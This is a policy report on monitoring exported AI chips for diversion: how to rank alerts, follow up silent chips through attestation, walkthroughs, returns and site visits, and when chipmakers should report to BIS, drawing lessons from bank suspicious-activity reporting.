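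Confirmation is also slow. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, examined two years of enforcement in which BIS opened 290 cases and closed seven. A case usually takes four to five years to investigate and close, so a model trained only on closed cases would reflect routes that smugglers may have abandoned years ago.

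A scorecard with conservative point values is the better choice for now. The monitor should save every finding and outcome, including findings that turned out to mean nothing, so that it can fit a model later.

Either method needs calibration, which means checking that its probabilities match what happens. If the monitor rates 100 cases at 20 percent, about 20 should turn out to involve diversion, though chance could easily produce anything from 12 to 28. If only 8 involve diversion, the monitor is probably overstating the risk. Ten cases are too few for this test, because there is an 11 percent chance that none would involve diversion even if the rating were right.

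If every estimated probability is double the true value, the ranking doesn't change. It goes wrong if the estimates are too high for one kind of case and about right for another. Overstating the risk from resellers, for example, would move their cases ahead of larger ones at cloud companies.

### Learning only from the cases investigated

A monitor that investigates only high-scoring cases can confirm its own mistakes. Suppose that smugglers are behind 5 percent of cases in both Malaysia and Thailand. The scorecard gives Malaysian cases more points, so inspectors check 200 there and 20 in Thailand. They find ten diversions in Malaysia and one in Thailand, which is 5 percent of checks in each country. If the monitor compares the totals instead of the rates, Malaysia looks ten times worse and gets even more points the next year.

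Comparing rates fixes that example but doesn't help with cases that nobody checks. If the monitor records them all as lawful, a model will learn that low-scoring cases are safe. Reserving perhaps a tenth of the hours for randomly chosen cases would give the monitor a fair sample of what the scorecard misses, although random checks alone won't stop someone who prepares for them.

Failed checks cause a similar problem. In the Russia and Belarus audit, BIS rated 544 of 676 checks favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Checks usually went unverified because officers couldn't get in, find the company or account for the goods. The failure rate is 5.6 percent counting only the unfavorable results and 19.5 percent counting the unverified ones too, so a model should treat unverified checks as a separate outcome.

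Country is the finding most likely to turn into a presumption of guilt. If 2 percent of chips in one country go astray compared with 0.5 percent elsewhere, an alert there deserves more weight, but 98 percent of the chips are still where they should be. Country can also enter the score several times, through the customer's address, shipping route and website language. The monitor should count it once, as part of the base rate, and let evidence about the company outweigh it. BIS's guidance lists the headquarters locations of a company and its parent as things to check, but not a director's nationality or surname, which should not affect the score.

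Smugglers can learn which countries score high and route their orders through others. A country's points therefore need regular review, using the rates from random checks.

### Evidence from tax audits and export checks

Tax authorities have much more experience with risk scores than export agencies do. Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though its selection process didn't use race. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it statistically.

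Much of the gap arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers. Elzayn and colleagues used results from random audits to simulate other ways of selecting their returns for audit. Selecting the returns with the most underpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants, but trying to minimize audits that find nothing tended to raise those rates.

That result supports ranking chip cases by expected yield instead of probability alone. It also shows that a score can single out a group without using the group as an input. But the evidence applies only partly to chip cases, because the IRS had a large set of random audits to learn from, which BIS lacks, and many errors on tax returns are honest mistakes.

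The evidence from export checks is weaker because BIS has hardly tested how it selects shipments. The inspector general interviewed the specialists who choose which shipments to check. Most did not mention using BIS's targeting guidelines, and one didn't know them. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, and another went back as far as five years. None had done a risk assessment or recorded why they chose particular shipments. They searched millions of records largely by hand and tracked the results in spreadsheets.

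The 5.6 percent unfavorable rate can't show whether the specialists chose better than chance, because there was no random sample for comparison. A higher rate alone wouldn't show this either. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports that just under a third of the State Department's checks on arms exports in fiscal 2025 ended unfavorably, but that could reflect better targeting, more violations among arms buyers or a stricter standard.

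### How many cases BIS could handle

In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the bill would add work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. CBO expected them to write rules, process license applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress, but did not mention sorting alerts.

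If all ten staff worked only on alerts, at 1,600 hours a year each, they would have 16,000 hours, enough for 800 cases at 20 hours each. But the middle row of the earlier forecast has about 54,000 alerts a year. If each were a separate case, the staff would have about 18 minutes per case. CBO's figure is more plausible for the March version of the bill, which it assessed, than for the broader reporting duty in Huizenga's June version.

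The existing staff have little time to spare. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (July 2026) that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) gives an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent.

Site visits are the tightest limit. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, and officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of them. Kessler said BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, which means each did roughly 65 checks a year across every kind of controlled export. If BIS used a tenth of its checks for AI chips, it could make about 180 visits a year.

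Kessler asked for 65 officials overseas and for 669 enforcement positions instead of 299. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* adds that the request includes 57 analysts, who would help most with ranking, for the office that selects end-use checks. But BIS doesn't always get what it requests. It asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, and its current funding appears to be about $235 million, because the same article describes the $450 million request for fiscal 2027 as a 91.5 percent increase. GAO, Congress's audit agency, also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

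More staff won't help with cases that everyone has forgotten. In a second audit, this one covering China and Hong Kong, the Office of Inspector General looked at 642 post-shipment checks that BIS had selected from about 9.3 million exports over five years. Ninety-nine were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. BIS managers learned of the problem only from the audit. Every case on a ranked list therefore needs a named person responsible for it and a due date. BIS's case system can't send reminders about overdue checks, and BIS plans to replace its outdated systems instead of adding that feature.

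## Checking a case: questions, remote proof and site visits

Whoever is responsible for a case should start with the check that takes the least effort and could settle it, and move to a more demanding one only if some chips are still unexplained. The table lists seven checks in roughly that order. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's untested judgments of how hard each method is to evade. They rate repeat measurement and attestation together, as parts of the delay-based check. The 25 hours for a site visit is the average if each of BIS's overseas officials did 65 checks a year and no other work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest the shipping deadline for returns, and the other times are assumptions.

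| Check | Staff time | Wait | Work for a lawful holder | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat measurement | Minutes | 3 days | None | High |
| Question to the operator | 1 hour | Up to 23 days | An hour or two | Not rated |
| Repair or transfer documents | 3 hours | 1–2 weeks | Half a day | Low |
| Fresh attestation from a powered-on chip | 1 hour | 1–3 days | A technician connects the server | High |
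| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | 6 hours | About a week | Half a day for two people | Medium |
| Return of a named chip | 5 hours | 24–48 hours to ship | A server stops while staff remove the chip | High |
| Site visit | 25 hours | Several weeks | A day of escorting inspectors | High |

### Asking the operator

Repeating the pings takes almost no effort and may end the case if the chip answers from the right area. If it stays silent, the monitor has learned only that the fault isn't brief, and the next step is to send a letter.

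A letter to the operator should ask for the building, room and rack of each silent chip, the date and reason it stopped responding, who outside the company can confirm this, and when the chip could next sign a reply. If the letter only asks where the chips are, the operator can answer "in storage". An honest operator can find most of the requested details in its inventory. If a diverter invents them, an inspector can visit the room it named and check with the repair depot it named, which may have no record of the chip. A diverter who receives the letter will also know that a check is coming, so the letter shouldn't reveal which chips the monitor will pick for later tests.

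Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks to work only against diverters of low to moderate sophistication. The best documents are those that come from someone other than the holder. For example, exporters file shipment details electronically with the US government before the goods leave, so BIS can check a suspicious invoice against that filing. But the filing records only what the exporter declared, so it can't confirm what is in the data hall a year later.

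Documents that agree with each other can all be false. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants in the Super Micro case and executives of a Southeast Asian company prepared records naming that company as the end user of servers that were going to China.

### Getting a signature from the chip

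Fresh attestation takes the least work of any check that can clear a silent chip without relying on the holder's word. A technician powers up the chip and connects it, and a landmark server runs the usual timed check. This is easy if the chip is in a server already in a rack. A loose GPU needs a compatible server with power and cooling, and the holder may not have one free.

The signature proves that the key is present, but the chip could be elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a GPU might be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then use the key on another machine in Kuala Lumpur and send the GPU to Shenzhen. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware, and re-identified up to 100 percent of GPUs in small-scale tests. Telling apart tens of thousands of chips of the same model would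 be much harder.

A reply is also evidence for only one day. A holder with enough warning could bring chips back for the check and then send them away again, so the monitor should keep the case open until normal replies have continued for some time, perhaps 30 days.

### Video walkthroughs

The delay can't show which building a chip is in, but a camera may. In an auditor-directed walkthrough, the company first sends its license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will take part. An employee then carries a camera through the data center while the auditor tells them which rack to go to, which server to open and what code to hold up. Avellar and Grunewald want the video to contain cryptographically signed times and locations. They also worry that AI could generate a live feed of a compliant data center, which unpredictable instructions make harder but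 not impossible.

An auditor could learn more from the session by combining it with attestation. The auditor would pick a server and have an employee unplug its network cable on camera while the monitor watches the signed replies. If the eight chips registered to that server stop responding, and start again when the cable is plugged back in, the machine on screen is very probably the one that holds them. The auditor should pick an idle server, since unplugging a busy one could ruin a customer's job.

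Avellar and Grunewald also describe permanent cameras for a site that needs repeated checks. Each camera is in view of another, which would record any tampering. Installing them to settle a single alert would make little sense.

### Asking for one chip back

In an open case, a short-notice return to a US embassy can test a specific chip instead of a randomly chosen one. Avellar and Grunewald would require shipment by an established carrier such as DHL, to make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. A late parcel, a missing chip or signs of tampering would lead to an investigation or a site visit. The receiving office needs secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica or a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

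They expect little burden on owners, because owners already replace failed chips. That is reasonable for a GPU on a separate card, but where eight GPUs share a board, removing one stops the other seven while the technician works.

A smuggler who can get one chip past customs could still meet the short deadline, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Checking one chip also reveals little about the others. If 8 chips out of 40 are missing, a single random request has a 20 percent chance of picking a missing one. Ten requests raise the chance of picking at least one to 92 percent, but they could interrupt every server in the group.

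### Site visits and staged servers

Inspectors can be fooled even on site. The Justice Department alleges that the Super Micro defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers where the Southeast Asian company was supposedly storing its purchases. Some were allegedly displayed in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection, after a broker and one of the defendants had prepared labels and serial-number stickers for them.

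The charges are unproven. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) points out that the company itself is not a defendant. The Vanguard USA reports that a broker has pleaded guilty in a $2.5 billion server diversion case in New York, which appears to be the same case.

If the allegation is right, an inspector who counted the boxes and read the stickers could have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who guides the visit against a list sent in advance, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should also look for altered labels and test whether the equipment works. The strongest form of inspection uses serial numbers as a first screen, then powers on the chip and confirms its identity with a signature from it.

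An inspector can check for replicas by powering up a random sample of servers rather than the whole warehouse. If half of 250 servers are replicas, powering up five gives a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 25 are replicas, the inspector needs to power up about 27 for a 95 percent chance. The inspector has to choose the servers, and the holder should arrange power for any in storage before the visit.

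At a site with no outside connection, the inspector can bring the random numbers on a laptop and check the signatures against the chipmaker's records. The server must first be disconnected from every network. Otherwise, since no landmark sets a time limit, an operator could forward a number to the real chip in China and pass back its signature.

A site visit is the most intrusive check for a lawful holder, which has to let strangers into a hall that may also contain its customers' machines. It also covers only the place the inspectors go, so finding a full hall in Kuala Lumpur doesn't show where a company's other 500 chips went. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on inspecting particular facilities in the 1980s contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons program.

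### CSET's comparison of pings and inspections

Ping-based checks are better value than physical inspections for finding diverted chips in the first place, according to Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. CSET therefore recommends pings with a few inspections.

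A result that holds in every scenario suggests that the gap is wide, unless the assumptions left out the conditions in which inspections do well. Figures from other sources also suggest a wide gap. The high-end estimates that Avellar and Grunewald cite are $12.5 million a year for landmark servers and $1 million for firmware. At those prices, a system that flags 4,000 of the 5,000 diverted chips in the fleet of one million would cost about $3,400 per diverted chip flagged. Random inspections, at the $200 each that CNAS assumed, would cost $40,000 per diverted chip found, because only one chip in 200 is diverted.

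That comparison understates the cost of the ping system, because an alert alone doesn't prove that a chip was diverted. If inspectors followed up all 53,750 alerts at $200 each, the total would rise to about $24 million, or $6,100 for each diverted chip, which is still much less than $40,000.

The same arithmetic supports including a few inspections. If inspecting a chip costs c dollars and finds diversion with probability p, each diverted chip found costs c/p on average. An alert raises p from 0.5 to 7.4 percent, so at $200 per chip inspected, the cost of finding a diverted chip falls from $40,000 to about $2,700. But $200 is plausible only when inspectors check many chips on one trip, because a visit to see eight chips takes nearly as much travel as a visit to see 2,000.

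Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about the checks that fall between pings and physical inspections. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only pings and physical inspections qualify at present. They judged video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip, such as GPS, insufficiently secure. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective and video as moderately effective.

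The two positions are easier to reconcile for follow-up than for routine monitoring. CSET was choosing methods that a company could rely on to satisfy BIS, and a method that a careful smuggler can fake is a poor choice for that purpose. An analyst with an open case only needs the check to be useful enough to justify the six hours it takes. A walkthrough saves a trip if it reveals an empty hall, and a visit can still follow if the hall looks full. Returns deserve a better grade than CSET gives them if the embassy powers up the chip and gets a signature from it, which isn't possible with a dead chip.

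### Rules for closing a case

The monitor should decide chip by chip, and close the case when no chip is left open.

| Evidence about a chip | Decision |
|---|---|
| Signed reply from the permitted area, then 30 days of normal replies | Close as lawful |
| The maker or repair depot confirms that it has that chip, and the license allows it | Close as lawful |
| An inspector gets its signature at a registered offline site | Close as lawful until the next audit |
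| Fast signed reply from a place the license doesn't allow | Escalate |
| A replica or an altered label in its place | Escalate |
| The supposed issuer of a document denies issuing it | Escalate |
| The holder misses a return deadline | Escalate to a site visit |
| A plausible explanation that only the holder supports | Leave unresolved |
| A police report of theft | Leave unresolved |
| The holder or its government blocks a visit | Leave unresolved, and apply the deadlines for silent chips |

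Escalating a case means handing it to investigators with the power to demand records. Reporting it to BIS at that point is a separate decision. A missed return deadline leads only to a visit, because couriers lose parcels and embassies close for holidays.

The police report belongs among the unresolved cases because it proves only that the company told the police about a theft, and a company that sold the chip could file the same report. If the chip was in fact stolen, that counts as diversion, whoever the thieves were.

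Each unresolved chip needs a date for its next check, and the monitor shouldn't count it as lawful in its statistics. Closing a case because the chip is in a lawful location doesn't clear whoever is using the chip.

### Sixty-four silent chips

Suppose eight servers with a total of 64 GPUs stop responding at a cloud company near Kuala Lumpur, while its other 92 servers work normally.

| Day of silence | Check | Result | Chips still open |
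|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Repeat measurement | Neighboring servers respond, these eight don't | 64 |
| 10 | Question to the operator | Two servers under repair in Taiwan, one spare, five in an offline hall for a bank | 64 |
| 14 | Repair documents and attestation | The depot has both servers, and all 16 chips sign replies there | 48 |
| 16 | Attestation of the spare | Eight chips reply from within 400 km of Kuala Lumpur | 48 |
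| 20 | Video walkthrough | The spare is in the registered building, and five servers are in the bank's hall | 48 |
| 40 | Site visit | 39 of the 40 chips in the bank's hall sign, and one is dead | 9 |
| 46 | Another 30 days of replies from the spare | No missed checks | 1 |
| 58 | The maker examines the dead GPU | The board matches the maker's records for that chip | 0 |

The company's answer on day 10 is prompt and detailed, but a diverter could have written it, so it isn't enough to close the inquiry into any of the chips. The depot's confirmation is enough to close it for 16 chips, because the license allows repairs there, but the monitor still has to watch for them to return.

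The reply from the spare server rules out China as its location. During the walkthrough, the auditor has an employee unplug the server on camera, and its eight chips stop responding, which shows that they are in the building. The company agrees to leave the server connected for a month.

The five servers in the bank's hall are harder to check. On video they have the right labels and their lights are on, but a good replica could look the same. The monitor decides against asking for one chip back, because that would stop one of the bank's servers and leave 39 chips unproven. Instead, BIS sends an official, who takes each server off the bank's internal network, gives every chip a new random number and collects 39 valid signatures.

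The last GPU doesn't start. The serial number on its sticker is correct, but a sticker isn't enough to prove which board it is, so the company sends the GPU to the maker under warranty. The maker identifies the board. If it hadn't been able to, that chip would have stayed unresolved while the other 63 were closed.

The case takes about 37 hours of staff time, 25 of them for the visit. The company could have prevented most of that work by registering the bank's hall as offline when it moved the servers there. An inspector would still have had to see the 40 chips, but could have done so on a scheduled audit of the whole site.

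## When to report an alert: lessons from bank suspicious-activity reports

A chipmaker that has escalated a case, or has failed to explain one, must still decide whether to tell BIS. US banks make a similar decision about odd-looking payments millions of times a year. The law punishes them for reporting too little but not too much, and the results are a warning for anyone writing a reporting rule for chips.

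### From an automated alert to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require banks to help the government trace money laundering, which includes hiding the criminal origin of money and moving funds for terrorism. One duty is to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Banks usually get from an alert to a report in four steps:

1. Software compares payments with set rules or with the customer's past behavior and raises an alert.
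2. An analyst reviews the alert and closes it if the customer's records explain the payment.
3. An investigator combines the remaining alerts into cases and may question the customer.
4. A compliance officer or committee decides whether the case meets the legal test. If it does, the bank sends a SAR, with a written account of the facts, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports.

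The duty to report generally starts at $5,000, according to GAO. At or above that amount, a bank must file a report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Because "has reason to suspect" is enough, a bank cannot avoid the duty by not looking.

A bank has 30 days to file a suspicious-activity report (SAR) after it first detects facts that could justify one, or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. An automated alert doesn't start the clock by itself, but the bank has to review it promptly. Telling the customer about a SAR is a crime. Federal law protects the bank from civil lawsuits over the report.

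A bank that fails to file a suspicious-activity report can face heavy fines and, if the failure was willful, prosecution, but banks aren't fined for reporting innocent customers. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists over $1.3 billion in civil penalties, nearly all against TD Bank.

### What happens to millions of reports

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million SARs, or about 13,000 a day, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, 2.2 million of them from banks, savings associations and credit unions. The two totals probably count different sets of filings, since the periods share nine months and timing alone can hardly explain a gap of 700,000.

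The best-known figures on how alerts become reports are much older. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. *Getting to Effectiveness* reports that these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. To comply with these rules, the 19 banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion a year.

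BPI's members want to file fewer reports, so they benefit if the reports look useless. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering* treats the 4 percent figure as the share of all 640,000 reports that agencies followed up, but the figure is a median across some of the banks, so it can't give that share. More importantly, the figure misses any SAR that an investigator reads in FinCEN's database without calling the bank.

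FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of that database in fiscal 2025. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, found at least one report on the main subject in 88.6 percent of the cases they opened. But only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with such a report, so the reports help far more often with cases that already exist. The FBI matched about 20,000 of the year's SARs to people it was investigating in five crime programs. That is 0.4 percent of all filings, though many other agencies also use them.

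Neither these figures nor FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 users, in which 91 percent called the data valuable, shows how many cases would have failed without the reports. FinCEN cautions that response rates were low and that it didn't check whether respondents were typical. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that objects to warrantless searches, adds that investigators will always value free information. Both sides can cite numbers that support their position, but the usefulness of an average SAR is unknown.

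### The "crying wolf" model

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) models why a bank would send so many reports that may be of little use. He assumes that a bank can't put everything it knows into a short report, so the government sees only whether the bank reported a transfer. If the government later proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

Let q be the chance that a transfer is laundering, given what the bank knows, and I the chance that the government uncovers the laundering without a report. A report costs the bank c and the fine is F. The bank will report whenever the expected fine is larger than the cost of reporting:

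q × I × F > c

If F is high enough, this holds even for transfers that the bank thinks are almost certainly innocent.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's check is right 90 percent of the time. It flags 1,080 transfers as suspicious, of which 90 are laundering and 990 are lawful. The chance of laundering is 8.3 percent for a flagged transfer and 0.11 percent for any other. If each report costs the bank $100 and the government uncovers 1 percent of unreported laundering, a fine above about $8.9 million per uncovered transfer makes it cheaper for the bank to report all 10,000.

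Those extra reports make the earlier ones less useful. In Takáts's model, the government's best level of effort on a transfer rises in proportion to the chance that the transfer is laundering. With the numbers above, if the bank reports only the suspicious transfers, the government uncovers the truth about 74 percent of them and catches 67 of the 100 launderers. If the bank reports everything, the government can't tell which transfers worried the bank, so it spreads its effort evenly, uncovers the truth about 9 percent of transfers and catches 9 launderers.

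A fine can also be too small to make checking worthwhile. If checking a transfer costs the bank $10, the fine must be at least $231,000. With a fine between $231,000 and $8.9 million, the bank checks every transfer and reports only the suspicious ones.

That range of fines disappears if reporting becomes too cheap. At $1 per report, a fine of $89,000 is enough to make the bank report everything, but making it check still takes $112,000, so no fine produces selective reports.

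Takáts proposes three remedies:

- *Lower fines* for missed reports, but not zero, since the bank would then stop checking.
- *A safe harbor*, under which regulators promise not to fine a bank that reports well for some period.
- *A fee for each report*, which the government could return to the industry as a whole so that it changes banks' choices without raising their total costs.

He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government would investigate more, so a bank that missed something would be more likely to get caught, and a smaller fine would have the same effect. That conclusion depends on the government having more investigators to assign.

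### Do banks really cry wolf?

Takáts found US trends that fit the model. Fines and restitution for money-laundering offenses rose sixfold from 1996 to 2001. Annual SAR filings by deposit-taking banks grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct looked suspicious, a practice called defensive filing.

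The trends are weak evidence because too much else changed at the same time. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, prosecutors had new priorities, and a laundering investigation could end in a charge other than laundering.

A stronger study from Italy suggests otherwise. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had no inspection. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Three of the researchers worked at the Bank of Italy or its anti-laundering unit, which have an interest in showing that inspections work, but they had detailed bank-level records that outsiders lack.

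dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion about Italy. They studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy began asking banks to judge risk instead of applying fixed criteria. False reports probably rose and missed laundering probably fell. But they inferred the fall in missed laundering from their model, since nobody can count laundering that no one found. They also cite earlier research in which the same kind of reform reduced over-reporting in the Netherlands and increased it in the United States.

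The mixed results make sense if banks respond to what regulators inspect. A fine for one missed transaction encourages a bank to report every similar transaction. BIS would do better to copy the inspections than the fines, because an inspector who reviews how a bank decided what to report can criticize careless reports as well as missing ones.

### FinCEN's recent changes

To reduce defensive work, FinCEN joined the federal banking regulators in October 2025 in publishing answers to frequently asked questions about SARs. A transaction near $10,000, the amount at which banks must report cash, does not require a SAR just because of its size. After filing, a bank doesn't have to run a separate review only to see whether the activity has continued. It also doesn't have to document a decision not to file, and if it chooses to, a short note is usually enough.

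FinCEN also postponed from 2026 to 2028 a rule requiring many investment advisers to run anti-money-laundering programs and file SARs. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings. The figure of 4.8 million SARs can't show whether the October guidance works, because it covers a fiscal year that ended before FinCEN published the guidance.

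### What counts as "credible information"?

A chipmaker under the Chip Security Act could have the same reason as a bank to report defensively. Under Huizenga's amendment, breaking the chip rules would count as breaking the main US export-control law, which allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. For 2,000 GPUs at $31,000 each, the fine could be $124 million. The amendment sets no penalty for reporting too much. Since software could forward alerts to BIS for almost nothing, the model predicts that a chipmaker worried about fines would forward all of them.

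The older "credible information" wording appears to prevent this. The text before the House in August 2025 would have required a license holder to report promptly if it "obtains credible information" that a chip is not at the licensed location, has gone to another user or has been tampered with (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

In that wording, "obtains" doesn't require anyone to look, so a chipmaker could avoid the duty by leaving its alerts unread. Banking law closes this gap with "has reason to suspect", and the chip rule should do the same. The word "credible" is vague. A fast signed reply from a forbidden country is credible by any standard, but lawyers could easily disagree about whether a month's silence is, since it means an 18 percent chance of diversion under the earlier assumptions.

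BIS could settle most questions about when to report an alert by requiring reports of any finding that would send a case to investigators, such as a replica in place of a server, and of any chip's silence that the holder still can't explain by a set date.

Huizenga's June wording has a different problem. It covers any failure to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a destination of concern, so what BIS receives depends on how long it allows for verification and repair. It will get nearly every alert if it allows three days, but mostly unexplained cases if it allows 30 and accepts a depot's confirmation as verification. If only a working ping counts, it will also get reports of every dead GPU that is still being repaired.

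### Three reporting thresholds

The earlier forecast for a fleet of one million chips had 53,750 alerts, 4,000 of them from diverted chips. Suppose that by day 30, holders have given supported explanations for 90 percent of the false alerts, and that diverters have passed off forged ones for 10 percent of the true alerts. Suppose also that the chipmaker can find independent evidence of diversion for 40 percent of the true alerts, and mistakenly finds it for 0.2 percent of the false ones. If ten BIS employees worked only on these reports, the results would be:

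| What the chipmaker reports | Chips reported | Share diverted | Diverted chips not reported | Usual timing | BIS time per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 53,750 | 7% | 1,000 | Day 3 | 18 minutes |
| Every unexplained case | 8,575 | 42% | 1,400 | Day 30 | 1.9 hours |
| Only corroborated cases | 1,700 | 94% | 3,400 | Day 60 or later | 9.4 hours |

Reporting every alert leaves the fewest diverted chips unreported, but if a proper investigation takes 10 hours per chip, BIS can investigate only 1,600 chips a year. If it picked those chips at random from the reports, it would find about 120 diverted chips under the first rule, 670 under the second and 1,500 under the third.

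The third rule looks best on those yields, and it might be best for an honest, diligent chipmaker. But under that rule, BIS would never learn about 2,400 diverted chips that did raise an alert. Corroborating an alert also often requires powers that a chipmaker doesn't have, such as the power to demand records from a freight company. It takes time, too. If a customer is diverting 100 chips a week, about 390 more leave between day 3 and day 30, and about 810 between day 3 and day 60.

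The best choice is for the chipmaker to report every unexplained case by day 30, but to flag corroborated cases and report them within a day or two. BIS could then work through the 1,700 flagged chips first and still have the rest on file. The ABA, a banking lobby, wants banks to have a similar way to mark their most important SARs. In Takáts's terms, a flag lets the reporter tell the government more than yes or no. Flags work only while they stay rare, so each should require a written reason.

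The server that went missing during the move near Kuala Lumpur shows the difference. Under the first rule, BIS would have received 2,000 alerts on the Monday after the move. Under the second, it would have received one report about eight chips after a month. Under the third, it would have received no report until somebody found evidence of where the server went.

BIS can learn about explained alerts without requiring a report on each one. When police reasonably suspect someone of money laundering or terrorism, FinCEN can ask thousands of institutions at once whether they have dealt with that person. In fiscal 2025 it sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses. If the rule required chipmakers to keep records of closed alerts for a few years, BIS could likewise ask every chipmaker for its closed alerts on a suspect company.

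Requiring a minimum number of chips before a case is reported would be a poor way to cut the number of reports further. According to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, doubling the dollar thresholds for SARs would have cut 2018 filings by only 21 percent, and law enforcement agencies still worried about losing those reports. Criminals also adapt to fixed limits. Launderers split cash into deposits just under $10,000, and a smuggler who knew that cases under eight chips went unreported would take seven at a time.

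### Where chips differ from payments

Chip alerts would have far fewer possible reporters than bank suspicious-activity reports do. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, although FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) attributes about 45 percent of SARs to ten of them. BIS would deal mainly with Nvidia and a few other chip designers, plus perhaps some server builders. It could visit each one every year and read a sample of its decisions. But having few reporters doesn't alone prevent over-reporting. Takáts's model has only one bank, and that bank still reports everything if the fine is high enough.

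Chips are also much easier to identify than money. A working chip can prove its identity by signing a random number, a check that has no equivalent for money transferred between accounts. A chipmaker can attach the signed replies, delay measurements and register entry to its report, so BIS can judge the evidence for itself. This removes one of the model's main assumptions and makes a large number of reports less harmful than in banking. It helps least with silent chips, because there may be no recent measurement to attach.

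It is also usually possible to find out whether a report about a chip was right. If a chip went silent because it was in a spare server that was switched off, a technician can power up the server the same afternoon, whereas bank investigators may spend years on a payment and never learn its purpose. BIS could therefore measure how many of each chipmaker's reports turn out to be false, and question any chipmaker that forwards every alert.

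Unlike a bank, a chipmaker sold the goods it would be reporting on, and this difference should worry BIS most. A bank may earn only a few dollars from a suspicious transfer, but reporting a cloud company can cost a chipmaker tens of millions of dollars in future orders. The report may also suggest that the chipmaker ignored warning signs before the sale. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, despite press reports of a large black market, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Eastland reports that at the Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the chief executive of having lied about what he knew.

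Adding the lost business to the model changes its advice. If L is the profit that the chipmaker expects to lose by singling out a customer, it reports only when

q × I × F > c + L

If a chip shipment has a 69 percent chance of diversion, BIS has a 10 percent chance of finding out without a report, and reporting has an expected cost of $1 million, the fine would have to exceed about $14.5 million before reporting paid off. Fines low enough to keep a bank from filing defensively might therefore be too low to get a chipmaker to report. A fee for each report would discourage reporting further.

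A chipmaker that wanted to protect a customer could even do so by forwarding every alert. It would meet its legal duty while making the customer's chips hard to notice among 50,000 others. This is another reason to require a person to review and explain each case before reporting it. The requirement would also discourage defensive filing, much as a fee would, because each report would take staff time. New Italian instructions for banks similarly allow software to help find anomalies but not to replace the reporter's own assessment, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The FIU issues new instructions*.

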